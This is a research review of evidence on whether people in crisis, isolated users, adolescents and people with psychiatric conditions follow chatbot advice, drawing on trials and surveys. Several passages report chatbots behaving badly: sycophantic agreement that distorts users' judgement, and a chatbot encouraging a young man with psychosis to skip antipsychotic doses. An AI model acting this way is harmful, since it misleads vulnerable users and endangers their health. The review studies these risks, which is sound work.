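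The survey probably gives too favourable a picture. It had no comparison group, and it could reach only people who survived the crisis and were well enough to spend about 45 minutes writing about it. Although 79 per cent of respondents said they were satisfied, satisfaction is weak evidence of benefit. Sharma and colleagues found that, in a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated by Claude users, those with moderate or severe distortion potential got a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs.

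In the UK trial, participants followed advice on very severe problems 62 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent overall, which gives some reason to think that people in serious trouble defer less. But a participant could rate a long-running illness or debt as very severe without being in crisis. Even if the lower rate applies to people in crisis, they would face the same expected harm from bad advice as participants overall if it hurt them about 1.2 times as much (76 / 62), and it could hurt someone who is suicidal far more than that. Nearly all the advice in the trial was sound, so the lower rate may also mean that people with the worst problems missed out on useful help.

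### What researchers cannot test

The most direct way to measure susceptibility is to give people right and wrong advice at random, as Shaw and Nave did with puzzles. An ethics board would almost certainly reject an experiment that randomly gave some suicidal people wrong advice about their safety. US rules for federally funded research require a board to find that researchers have minimised the risks and that those remaining are reasonable given the expected benefits. They also call for extra safeguards for participants who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. A crisis can also impair the judgement a person needs to give consent.

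Precautions also limit what researchers can learn from less risky studies. Ajmani and colleagues excluded anyone under 18, asked for written accounts because these carry less risk of reviving trauma than spoken ones, and did not request the chatbot conversations. They interviewed 16 clinicians and mental health advocates instead of questioning respondents further. These choices protected people, but without the conversations nobody could judge whether the chatbots had given good advice. The UK trial's filter for harmful replies similarly limited what researchers could learn.

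Researchers can still compare replies they have good reason to think are safe. Ajmani and colleagues cite a project by Dobias and colleagues that offered a short online exercise to people who searched Tumblr for terms related to self-harm or suicide. The exercise reduced self-hate. Ajmani and colleagues recommend first helping people decide whom to contact and what to say, and a chatbot trial could compare this with giving them a helpline number. Researchers could ask participants the next day whether they had contacted anyone, which would show how often people in crisis follow good advice. To learn how often they follow bad advice about their own safety, researchers have to rely on records of conversations that have already gone wrong.

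## Isolated and lonely users

Isolation can last for years, whereas a crisis usually passes. Isolation means having few people to talk to, while loneliness is the feeling of having less company than one wants. A student in a busy shared house may be lonely, and a retired man who sees his neighbours once a month may not be. But the retired man, unlike the student, has nobody to ask whether a chatbot's advice makes sense.

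Isolation could make chatbot advice riskier in three ways, and all of them may be at work in the same person.

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Lonely people turn to chatbots for company | Loneliness predicts a later rise in chatbot use |
| Displacement | Chatbot use replaces contact with people | People become more isolated when researchers randomly assign them to use a chatbot, or less isolated when assigned to stop |
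| Missing second opinion | Isolated people have nobody to correct bad advice | Isolated people act on the same bad advice more often, and the gap shrinks when they can consult someone |

A single survey cannot show whether lonely people turn to chatbots (selection) or chatbot use replaces human contact (displacement), since both predict that lonely people use chatbots more. Both affect how much chatbot advice people receive, but only having no one to give a second opinion makes them more likely to follow bad advice once they have it.

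Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, argue that friends and relatives can offer honest pushback when a flattering chatbot has distorted someone's judgement. Suppose two people each believe half of the bad advice they get. One of them mentions the advice she believes to a friend half the time, and the friend talks her out of it on 60 per cent of those occasions. She acts on 35 per cent of the bad advice (0.5 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6)), while the other, who has no friend to ask, acts on 50 per cent. Both are equally likely to believe bad advice, so an experiment that measured belief straight after the conversation would find no difference between them. The argument assumes that friends judge better than the chatbot, although they will sometimes talk people out of good advice too.

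### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation. Some participants chose their own topics, some got a daily personal topic, such as what they were most grateful for, and some got an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology.

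Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (feeling a need for it and distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life). On average, participants were very slightly less lonely at the end of the trial but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so a seasonal change such as the end of the holidays could explain both results.

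The differences between conditions were small. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics were slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who chose their own topics. People also spent longer with the voices (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so the adjustment may hide part of the voices' effect.

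People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjustment for their starting scores. This is good evidence that heavy users are worse off, but not that heavy use is the cause, because heavy use was voluntary. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day, close to the required minimum, while the heaviest user spent almost 28. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result, and adjusting for starting scores would not remove that effect.

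### Starting, continuing and stopping

Some evidence suggests that isolated or lonely people are more likely to turn to chatbots for companionship. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) reports that chatbot users with smaller social networks were slightly more likely to say they wanted companionship. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and found that people who felt less socially connected later used chatbots more for social purposes.

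Folk and Dunn's evidence for displacement depended on the measure. Increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but it did not significantly predict lower scores on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. They urge caution because the analyses were exploratory.

Randomised studies have found that talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness briefly, but the relief does not seem to build up. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that companion chatbots, designed for friendship or romance, relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and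 the word games were more habit-forming.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour. The more relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended and keener to seek AI companionship in future, but had no detectable effect on loneliness or social connection.

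Kirk and colleagues also measured reliance, which included acting on the chatbot's advice. Reliance was about 3 points higher on a 100-point scale with the eager versions, and about 9 points higher among people assigned to emotional topics than among those assigned to politics. The second difference is unsurprising, because people have little to act on after a conversation about housing policy.

Giving up AI assistants had a clearer effect on loneliness than starting to use them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. That group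 also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations.

Most of these people (84 per cent) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. In written comments, about 8 per cent of the two-week group said they had turned to people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. Chatbots may therefore displace human advisers even when users don't treat them as friends.

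One weakness of the trial is that participants knew which group they were in. All of them had also been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so the sample probably missed people who felt unable to stop. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. Giving up AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

Removing a chatbot reduces loneliness even though adding one does not increase it, and length of use may explain the difference. A few minutes of assigned conversation may leave a person's habits intact, whereas someone who has taken every question to ChatGPT for two years may have stopped asking colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found some support for this. People who had held their accounts longest benefited most from stopping, although the amount of time they normally spent each day made no difference.

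### Dependence on companion apps

The longest study of companion users is consistent with chatbots displacing human contact, but it cannot establish that they do. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more later on. People who were more engaged with it at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being.

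The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they cannot tell whether chatbot use reduced it or whether people who already spent less time with others used chatbots more. Engagement at the start did not directly predict later well-being. Almost two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment website, and people with lower well-being were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for measured differences like this one, but could not correct for unmeasured ones.

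Dependence and loneliness do not always go together. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a group of companion chatbot users who report less loneliness but more problematic use, whom Liu and colleagues call "satisfied dependents". A company that tracked only loneliness would count these users as successes.

### Emotional deference in real conversations

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, looked for signs of dependence in what users wrote. They analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, after excluding pure role-play. They define "emotional overreliance" as turning to an AI for emotional support in a way that becomes intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. This differs from overreliance in the sense of accepting a wrong output, because the AI's advice need not be wrong.

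Three to five people coded each conversation for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance and, separately, for 35 kinds of harm related to the chatbot. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63 per cent of conversations, and at least one harm in 10.5 per cent. The behaviours include treating the chatbot as a friend and confiding in it, which many people do without trouble, so the 63 per cent does not measure unhealthy dependence. Five conversations contained about 60 per cent of the messages that showed any of the behaviours.

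One of the 14 behaviours, "emotional deference", is close to deference as psychologists study it. Users who show it give the chatbot real authority over personal matters, such as what their feelings mean or whether to end a relationship. The coders found it 87 times in 13 conversations. One man asked a chatbot playing a psychologist whether he should keep trying to see someone he liked. A woman told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she and her boyfriend broke up and it went badly. She also wrote that she was sad to be confiding in an AI because she felt she had nobody else.

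Emotional deference coincided with a harm 20 times. The most common harm was dependency, with six cases, followed by negative emotions, sadness and undermined confidence, with two each. Dependency is nearly part of what deference means, so those six cases are weak evidence of further harm. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that these overlaps do not show causation. They did not score whether the chatbot's advice was right, or compare lonely users with others.

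The researchers then tested whether language models could detect the behaviours. For emotional deference, the best set-up had an F1 score of 0.93. This score combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. However, the researchers tested many set-ups and chose the best one using the same conversations. They also built the test set so that one message in five was a real case, compared with only about one user message in 146 in the full set of conversations.

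Suppose the detector found 93 per cent of real cases in the test and 93 per cent of its flags were correct. A rough calculation suggests that at the natural rate, only between a quarter and two thirds of its flags would be correct. The share would be about two thirds if the detector confused deference only with the other 13 behaviours, and about a quarter if it made mistakes equally often on all messages.

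The models met the researchers' standard for 12 of the 14 behaviours. They never detected the other two, one of which was a user indicating less need to talk to other people. That is probably the clearest sign of growing isolation, but the coders had found only five examples of it.

### Do lonely people accept wrong advice more often?

Nearly all of these studies measured attachment, dependence, loneliness or time spent, none of which can substitute for measuring deference. For example, some suicidal users relied on Claude but refused to contact a crisis service. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it, but they measured trust at the end of the trial and did not test whether anyone accepted wrong answers.

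Ibrahim and colleagues come closest to a direct test. They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so uncritical agreement could be bad advice. People with the sycophantic version said they were more likely to act on its advice. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others.

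People with weaker social ties were not more affected by sycophancy, which is evidence against the idea that it works mainly on isolated people. But the test covered only the main outcomes: feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility, self-regard and preference for AI advice. None of these measures whether someone followed bad advice. There seems to be no published experiment comparing how lonely and well-connected people act on the same right and wrong advice.

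Another experiment by the same team suggests that people with plenty of friends can also lose the second opinion, because friends can't correct advice they never hear about. After one conversation about a personal problem, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough than people who had used the neutral one. They also expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand. Both effects were small.

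There is even less evidence on older people who live alone. Julian De Freitas, who studies AI companions, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that older people are among the loneliest groups. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, older participants ended up slightly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but the average participant was 40 and the analysis was exploratory. In the UK advice trial, older people were slightly less likely to say they had followed the chatbot's advice. The two results are compatible because emotional dependence is different from following advice.

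## Adolescents

Survey estimates of how many teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support vary widely. In the United States, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) found that 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. *General-purpose AI as a source of mental health support amongst 24,000 adolescents* (Okechukwu, Bear and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.7 per cent of pupils in English schools had used one for mental health support, yet the Youth Endowment Fund's *AI and Teenagers* gives a figure of 25 per cent for England and Wales.

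| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, November 2025 | 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 (median 17) from a national panel | Ever asking a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% |
| English schools, February to May 2025 | 24,132 pupils, mostly aged 11 to 18 (mean 14) | Using an AI platform for mental health support in the past year | 2.7% |
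| England and Wales | Nearly 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 | Using an AI chatbot for mental health support in the past year | 25% |

Age and timing account for part of the gap between the American survey and the English school survey. Among the Americans, 23 of the 229 aged 12 to 14 (10 per cent) had asked a chatbot for this kind of advice, compared with 78 of the 315 aged 18 to 21 (25 per cent). An earlier survey by the American team, which Okechukwu and colleagues date to February and March 2025, used slightly different wording and found a rate of 13.1 per cent. If use among the youngest group grew at the same pace, about 7 per cent of them would have asked a chatbot by early 2025, which is still two and a half times the English figure.

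Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the surveys worded their questions. The English survey asked pupils what mental health support they had received, and listed AI alongside information websites and specialist services. Okechukwu and colleagues think this may have produced a lower estimate than asking people what they use AI for. OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 15-year-old in Texas who was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. The American survey would count him, but he might not think of that as mental health support.

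A difference between the two countries is unlikely to be the main explanation, given the Youth Endowment Fund's figure of 25 per cent. The word "support" can't explain everything either, because that survey also asked about support in the past year. Its respondents were older on average than the English pupils, more than half of whom were in the school stage for ages 11 to 14. The English schools had volunteered and were mostly in Oxfordshire and Liverpool. About a quarter of the pupils who agreed to do the survey never reached the question about AI. Estimates for adults vary just as much. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites a review in which the share of AI users who used it for their mental health ranged from 3 to 70 per cent across studies.

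The English survey is more useful for comparing pupils because they all answered the same question. Pupils from minority ethnic backgrounds were more likely to use chatbots for support, with odds about 3.3 times as high for Asian pupils after adjustment for other characteristics. The odds were 2.2 times as high for trans and gender-diverse pupils, 1.9 times for those who often went without enough food and 1.6 times for those who were often lonely. Pupils who had harmed themselves or had more symptoms of depression and anxiety were also more likely to use chatbots for support. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 38 per cent of victims of serious violence had used them for this purpose, compared with 23 per cent of teenagers with no experience of it. These differences show which teenagers are more likely to use chatbots for support, but not which are more likely to be swayed by them.

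Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, but Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, found that 58 per cent of those aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot. Companies that want to enforce an age limit need a way to estimate users' ages.

### Other help and scepticism

Of the 662 English pupils who had used AI for support, 92.1 per cent had also received another kind of support and 46.1 per cent had used formal services such as health or social care. Fifty-two had relied on AI alone. In the American survey, people who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot about it.

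Most children would rather talk to a person than a chatbot about their feelings or personal problems. When Common Sense Media asked whom they would turn to first, 56 per cent chose a trusted adult, 32 per cent a friend and 5 per cent a chatbot. More would ask a chatbot first about schoolwork (23 per cent) or health (12 per cent). Children who were often lonely were more likely to turn to a chatbot first about their feelings (14 per cent) than those who were rarely or never lonely (3 per cent).

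MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026) describes research in which one in five young people used no AI tools and about a third had a "healthy, arms-length relationship" with them. Among young people who used chatbots for support, 55.9 per cent in England found it helpful, compared with 91.7 per cent in the United States, but the American survey had no neutral option. The shares who called it unhelpful were closer, at 12.8 per cent in England and 8.3 per cent in the United States.

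Even adolescents who have other help may have nobody checking the chatbot's advice. McBain and colleagues found that 63.3 per cent of those who had asked for mental health advice had told nobody, and only 16.4 per cent had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. A girl may see a counsellor every week and never mention that a chatbot has told her to stop speaking to her sister. The Jed Foundation's *AI can be a bridge to care* describes a survey in which 65 per cent reported turning to AI because they had no one they trusted to confide in. The English and American findings are compatible, because a teenager can receive help from a school or clinic without trusting anyone there enough to confide in them.

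### When young people discount an unreliable source

Developmental psychologists use the term "selective trust" for the ability to believe some informants and discount others. In a 2004 design by Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris, a preschool child hears one adult name familiar objects correctly and another name them wrongly. Each adult then names an object the child has never seen, and children tend to accept the name from the adult who was right before. Later experiments by Elisabeth Pasquini and colleagues found that three-year-olds favoured the more accurate adult only when that adult was always right, while four-year-olds could do so even when both adults made mistakes.

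A teenager should therefore have no trouble discounting a chatbot that is plainly wrong. But the preschoolers could judge the adults only because they already knew what a ball or a cup was called. A 14-year-old who asks whether a new medicine will make her gain weight has no such knowledge to check the answer against. Adults face the same difficulty. Jones and colleagues predicted that even without feedback, their students would notice indirect signs that a chatbot was unreliable, such as a change in its style of argument, and rely on it less, but the students did not.

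Teenagers may be less able than adults to check a chatbot's answers to many personal questions, because they have had fewer jobs, relationships and illnesses to compare them with. They may also misunderstand the chatbot. In Common Sense Media's survey, 35 per cent of children knew that AI cannot tell true things from false ones, and 51 per cent had heard from a school or teacher about how to tell whether information from AI is accurate. The first figure may understate what children understand, because chatbots answer many factual questions correctly and a child who has noticed this could reasonably give the "wrong" response. It also can't show that children know less than adults without adults' answers to the same question.

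Sensitivity to peers could make a teenager more or less likely to follow a chatbot's advice. A boy who dreads looking foolish in front of his friends may ask a chatbot instead, and its approval may matter more to him if he gets little from them. But if his friends laugh at people who confide in chatbots, he may ignore good advice from one. Testing for these effects would require measuring how much each teenager cares about peers' opinions and then whether they follow the chatbot's advice.

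### A warm chatbot and a plain one

In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how young adolescents see it. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and their children aged 11 to 15. Each person read two short conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored the student's ideas for a group project.

In one conversation, the chatbot used a "relational" style, writing that it cared, was proud of the student and would always be there to listen. In the other, it used a "transparent" style, stating that AI does not experience feelings and referring to what research shows or what many students go through. Both conversations were about 175 words long. In each, the chatbot encouraged the student to raise the problem with the group, and by the end the student planned to say something the next day.

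| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot (27 adolescents wanted neither). Among all participants, about 60 per cent of adolescents and 50 per cent of parents chose the relational style. The difference between the two groups is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about whether parents chose for themselves or for their child. A parent might enjoy a warm chatbot but want a plainer one for their child.

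The adolescents also rated the relational chatbot higher than the other on five-point scales for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83), human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). The effect on trust was the smallest of the three and was measured with a single question. Kim and colleagues do not list it among the effects that held after further adjustment for AI use and diagnoses.

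The researchers conclude that adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, which would make the transparent style an attractive choice for a teen version of a chatbot. But adolescents may well have found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful. Its average helpfulness score was 3.88, compared with 4.29 for the relational chatbot. This difference was larger than the one for trust and narrowly missed statistical significance in the researchers' analysis.

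Adolescents who preferred the relational style had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety and stress. On scales where the average young person scores about 50 and the standard deviation is 10, their family relationships averaged 46.6, compared with 51.9 for adolescents who preferred the transparent style, and their anxiety averaged 51.3, compared with 44.9. Parents also rated their peer relationships lower than those of adolescents who liked both styles equally. The groups did not differ significantly in depressive symptoms, or in social isolation when compared in pairs.

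Kim and colleagues describe the relational style as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents, but an anxiety score of 51.3 is close to average. The unusual group was the one that preferred the transparent chatbot. It included only about 35 adolescents, who were calmer than most. These results suggest that most young adolescents like a warm chatbot, and that the few who prefer a plain one tend to have fewer worries and better relationships at home. The study cannot show whether difficulties at home lead adolescents to prefer warm chatbots or whether another factor, such as parenting style, affects both.

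Participants in this experiment read about someone else's problem and did not receive or act on advice themselves. The chatbots in both conversations gave much the same sensible suggestion. Preferring the warmer chatbot could lead a teenager to use it more often, but the experiment doesn't show whether it would also make her believe a wrong answer. Even for adults, the two experiments on warmth by Yazan and colleagues had conflicting results.

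### Trust among students in Shanghai

For *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 152 chatbot users, with an average age of almost 16, at one junior high school and two high schools in Shanghai. The researchers expected trust in chatbots to rise with AI literacy, a settled sense of identity and psychological resilience (the ability to recover from stress), and to fall with social anxiety.

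Only resilience was significantly related to trust, and it accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation. More resilient students trusted chatbots slightly more, which gives little support to the idea that the most fragile teenagers trust them most. Social anxiety was not significantly related to trust overall, but among students older than about 16 and a half, the more anxious ones trusted chatbots less. The researchers found this pattern among older students after their main predictions had mostly failed, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

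Qiu and colleagues call the students' trust relatively high, based largely on interviews with 15 of them, but the average survey score was 36.2 on a scale from 12 to 60, almost exactly the midpoint. The interviewees were experienced users who had volunteered, so they may have been more enthusiastic than their classmates. They also mostly had schoolwork in mind. One said that if she was unsure between answers and the chatbot chose a different one, "I'll definitely believe it". Several were much warier of chatbots as confidants, and one complained that unconditional agreement gave only short-lived comfort.

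Fourteen of the 15 had seen a chatbot make mistakes, such as inventing references for an essay, yet they kept using it. This can be reasonable if a student relies on the chatbot selectively, for example by checking the references and using the rest, but handing in the essay unchecked is overreliance. A trust score does not measure this difference.

Boys trusted chatbots more than girls did, with average trust scores of 39.1 and 34.5. The boys in Kim's study also trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than the girls did. But in the American survey, girls and young women had about twice the odds of having asked a chatbot for mental health advice. If these patterns hold more widely, girls ask for such advice more often but trust chatbots less, and a company that judged risk by use alone would overlook the boys.

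### Giving students wrong answers

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a way to directly study how children respond to chatbot errors. Students write instructions for their own chatbot and test it. A separate AI model grades the instructions for clarity, coherence and how specific their constraints are. If any grade is low, the system rewrites the chatbot's reply to be fluent but materially wrong, and nothing on the screen reveals the change. The errors stop once the instructions improve.

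This set-up gives students practice with convincing mistakes, but it is a poor way to compare how susceptible they are. Students who write vague instructions see more wrong answers, so they have more chances to be fooled, and they may also know less about the subject. The set-up could also lead students to think that a well-written prompt guarantees a true answer.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during quizzes, and concluded that they had not over-relied on it. It reports that students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 conversations, more often than they followed an incorrect one. In another 66, students followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong.

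These counts depend on how often ChatGPT was right. Suppose it gives 90 right suggestions and 10 wrong ones, and students reject 20 of the right ones and accept 8 of the wrong ones. Underreliance is then more than twice as common as overreliance, even though students accept 80 per cent of the wrong suggestions. The finding shows that students often reject correct help, but not that they are good at spotting errors.

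### Comparing adolescents with adults

None of these studies gave adolescents and adults the same wrong advice and compared how many in each group followed it. Kim and colleagues came closest by showing the same conversations to parents and children, but they measured preference and did not analyse the parents' trust ratings. In their sample, younger adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than older ones, though age accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust.

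Evidence from adults is of little help with adolescents, because extending the UK trial's slight age trend down to a 13-year-old would be a guess. The effect of age may also depend on the question. A teenager could know more than her parents about a social media app but much less about a rental contract.

Following bad advice could harm an adolescent more than an adult, because she may have less money and freedom to correct a mistake, and a bad decision about school can affect her for years. It could also harm her less, because parents and teachers can stop her from acting on some advice, such as to sign a loan or leave home, if they know about it.

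The American survey allows a comparison by age for only one part of the risk, exposure, and only up to age 21. People aged 18 to 21 were about two and a half times as likely as those aged 12 to 14 to have asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Among those who had asked, the share who did so at least monthly did not differ significantly by age. If the advice was equally good for both groups, the younger group would have to follow bad advice two and a half times as often, or suffer two and a half times as much from it, to face the same average harm across everyone in the age group, including the many who never ask. A 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot every night could still be at greater risk than a 20-year-old who does the same.

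## People with psychiatric conditions

A psychiatric diagnosis alone is little help in predicting whether someone will defer to a chatbot. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may ask forty times whether she left the gas on and never stay convinced by the answer. A man in a manic episode may ask once whether to leave his job. He may follow the answer and resign within the hour, or ignore a cautious one because he feels sure he knows better. He could lose more from a single wrong answer than she could, even though she gets far more advice.

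### How conditions could change deference

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can involve hallucinations and delusions, which are fixed false beliefs. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence, a habit psychologists call jumping to conclusions. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Technological folie à deux* that this habit may put them at greater risk from chatbots. They may jump to conclusions because they give new information too much weight compared with what they already believed. Suppose a piece of evidence should move someone from even odds to 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent sure. A person who counts it three times will reach about 3.4 to 1 (1.5³), or 77 per cent sure.

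People who give new information too much weight should be easier to talk out of a false idea as well as into one. But people also discount evidence against what they already believe, and a fixed delusion is an extreme case of this. If both tendencies are present, a chatbot may have the most influence, good or bad, while a belief is still forming. Once the delusion is fixed, the chatbot's agreement would still strengthen it, but its corrections would have little effect.

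Mistrust of other people could also increase a chatbot's influence. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man with a first episode of psychosis who grew secretive with his parents and spent several hours a day talking to a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". When he worried about his antipsychotic medication, the chatbot agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors thought this had probably contributed to his poor response to treatment, but said he might have skipped doses anyway because he did not recognise that he was ill.

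Mania brings high mood, racing thoughts, little sleep and inflated confidence. It could make people quick to act on encouragement and dismiss caution, so the average rate at which they follow advice would be a poor measure of their risk.

Depression could make people more or less likely to defer to a chatbot. Those who doubt their own judgement may leave decisions to it, but those who feel hopeless or exhausted may not act on what it suggests. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes a woman in her mid-20s with both major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. She had done well at work and socially, but came to rely on ChatGPT to write emails, interpret what people meant, predict the future and make decisions. She grew increasingly uncomfortable doing these things alone. Deference can therefore reduce someone's confidence even when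 the advice is sound, though it is not possible to tell from one patient with both conditions which of them mattered.

For people with social anxiety, a chatbot offers conversation without the risk of rejection. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that these users may come to prefer it to human company and so lose chances to test their fears and recover. That preference would expose them to more chatbot advice, but would not necessarily make them trust it more. Among the older students in the Shanghai survey, those with more social anxiety trusted chatbots less.

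In OCD, the main concern is reassurance seeking. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* explains it as negative reinforcement, in which a behaviour becomes more likely because it ends something unpleasant. For example, a woman anxious about whether the gas is off asks a chatbot, and the answer relieves her. When the doubt returns, she is more likely to ask again. A partner might eventually refuse to answer, but a chatbot will usually reply every time.

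Even if every one of those replies were correct, the habit could still make her OCD worse, because the harm comes from how often she asks. *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* lists exposure and response prevention among the effective treatments. In this treatment, patients face a doubt without checking or asking, so an answer that would help most people works against it.

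Chatbots can play a larger role in some disorders related to obsessive-compulsive disorder than in others. People with body dysmorphic disorder, who are preoccupied with supposed flaws in their appearance, can upload photographs and repeatedly ask a chatbot to judge how they look. People who hoard can ask what else to check before throwing something away. A chatbot has less of a role in compulsive hair-pulling, because the relief comes mainly from the physical act.

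These accounts are largely theoretical, but adults with OCD describe similar habits with older technology. *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* describes a participant who saw a video linking a favourite food to liver disease and then spent hours every day researching diets.

The argument about autism, which is a developmental condition and not an illness, is the most speculative. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that people with autistic traits may be more likely to see human qualities in a chatbot and to use it in place of difficult social situations. Neither tendency would necessarily make them believe wrong answers. Dohnány and colleagues cite a general-knowledge experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, in which seeing a chatbot as intelligent predicted changes of belief better than seeing it as conscious.

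### Young adults at elevated risk of psychosis

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) analysed a July 2025 survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Respondents completed a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis, such as fleeting hallucinations, and how distressing they were. The 267 people (28 per cent) who scored 20 or more were classed as at elevated risk. The score is a screening result, not a diagnosis, and far fewer than 28 per cent of young adults will ever develop a psychotic disorder.

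People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried generative AI, but those who had tried it used it more often and were more likely to see it in a human role. Every row of the table except the first covers only the 846 people who had used it.

| | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used generative AI | 90% | 88% | – |
| Used a chatbot several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 |
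| Started six or more conversations a day | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 |
| Had used one on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 |
| Usually spent over 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (not significant) |
| Saw AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% | 3.08 |
| Saw AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% | 2.62 |
| Saw AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% | 2.52 |
| Saw AI as a companion | 46.9% | 33.4% | 1.76 |

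The at-risk group used chatbots more often, but not clearly for longer each time. Risk scores correlated more strongly with using AI for emotional support (0.33) than with using it to automate tasks (0.15).

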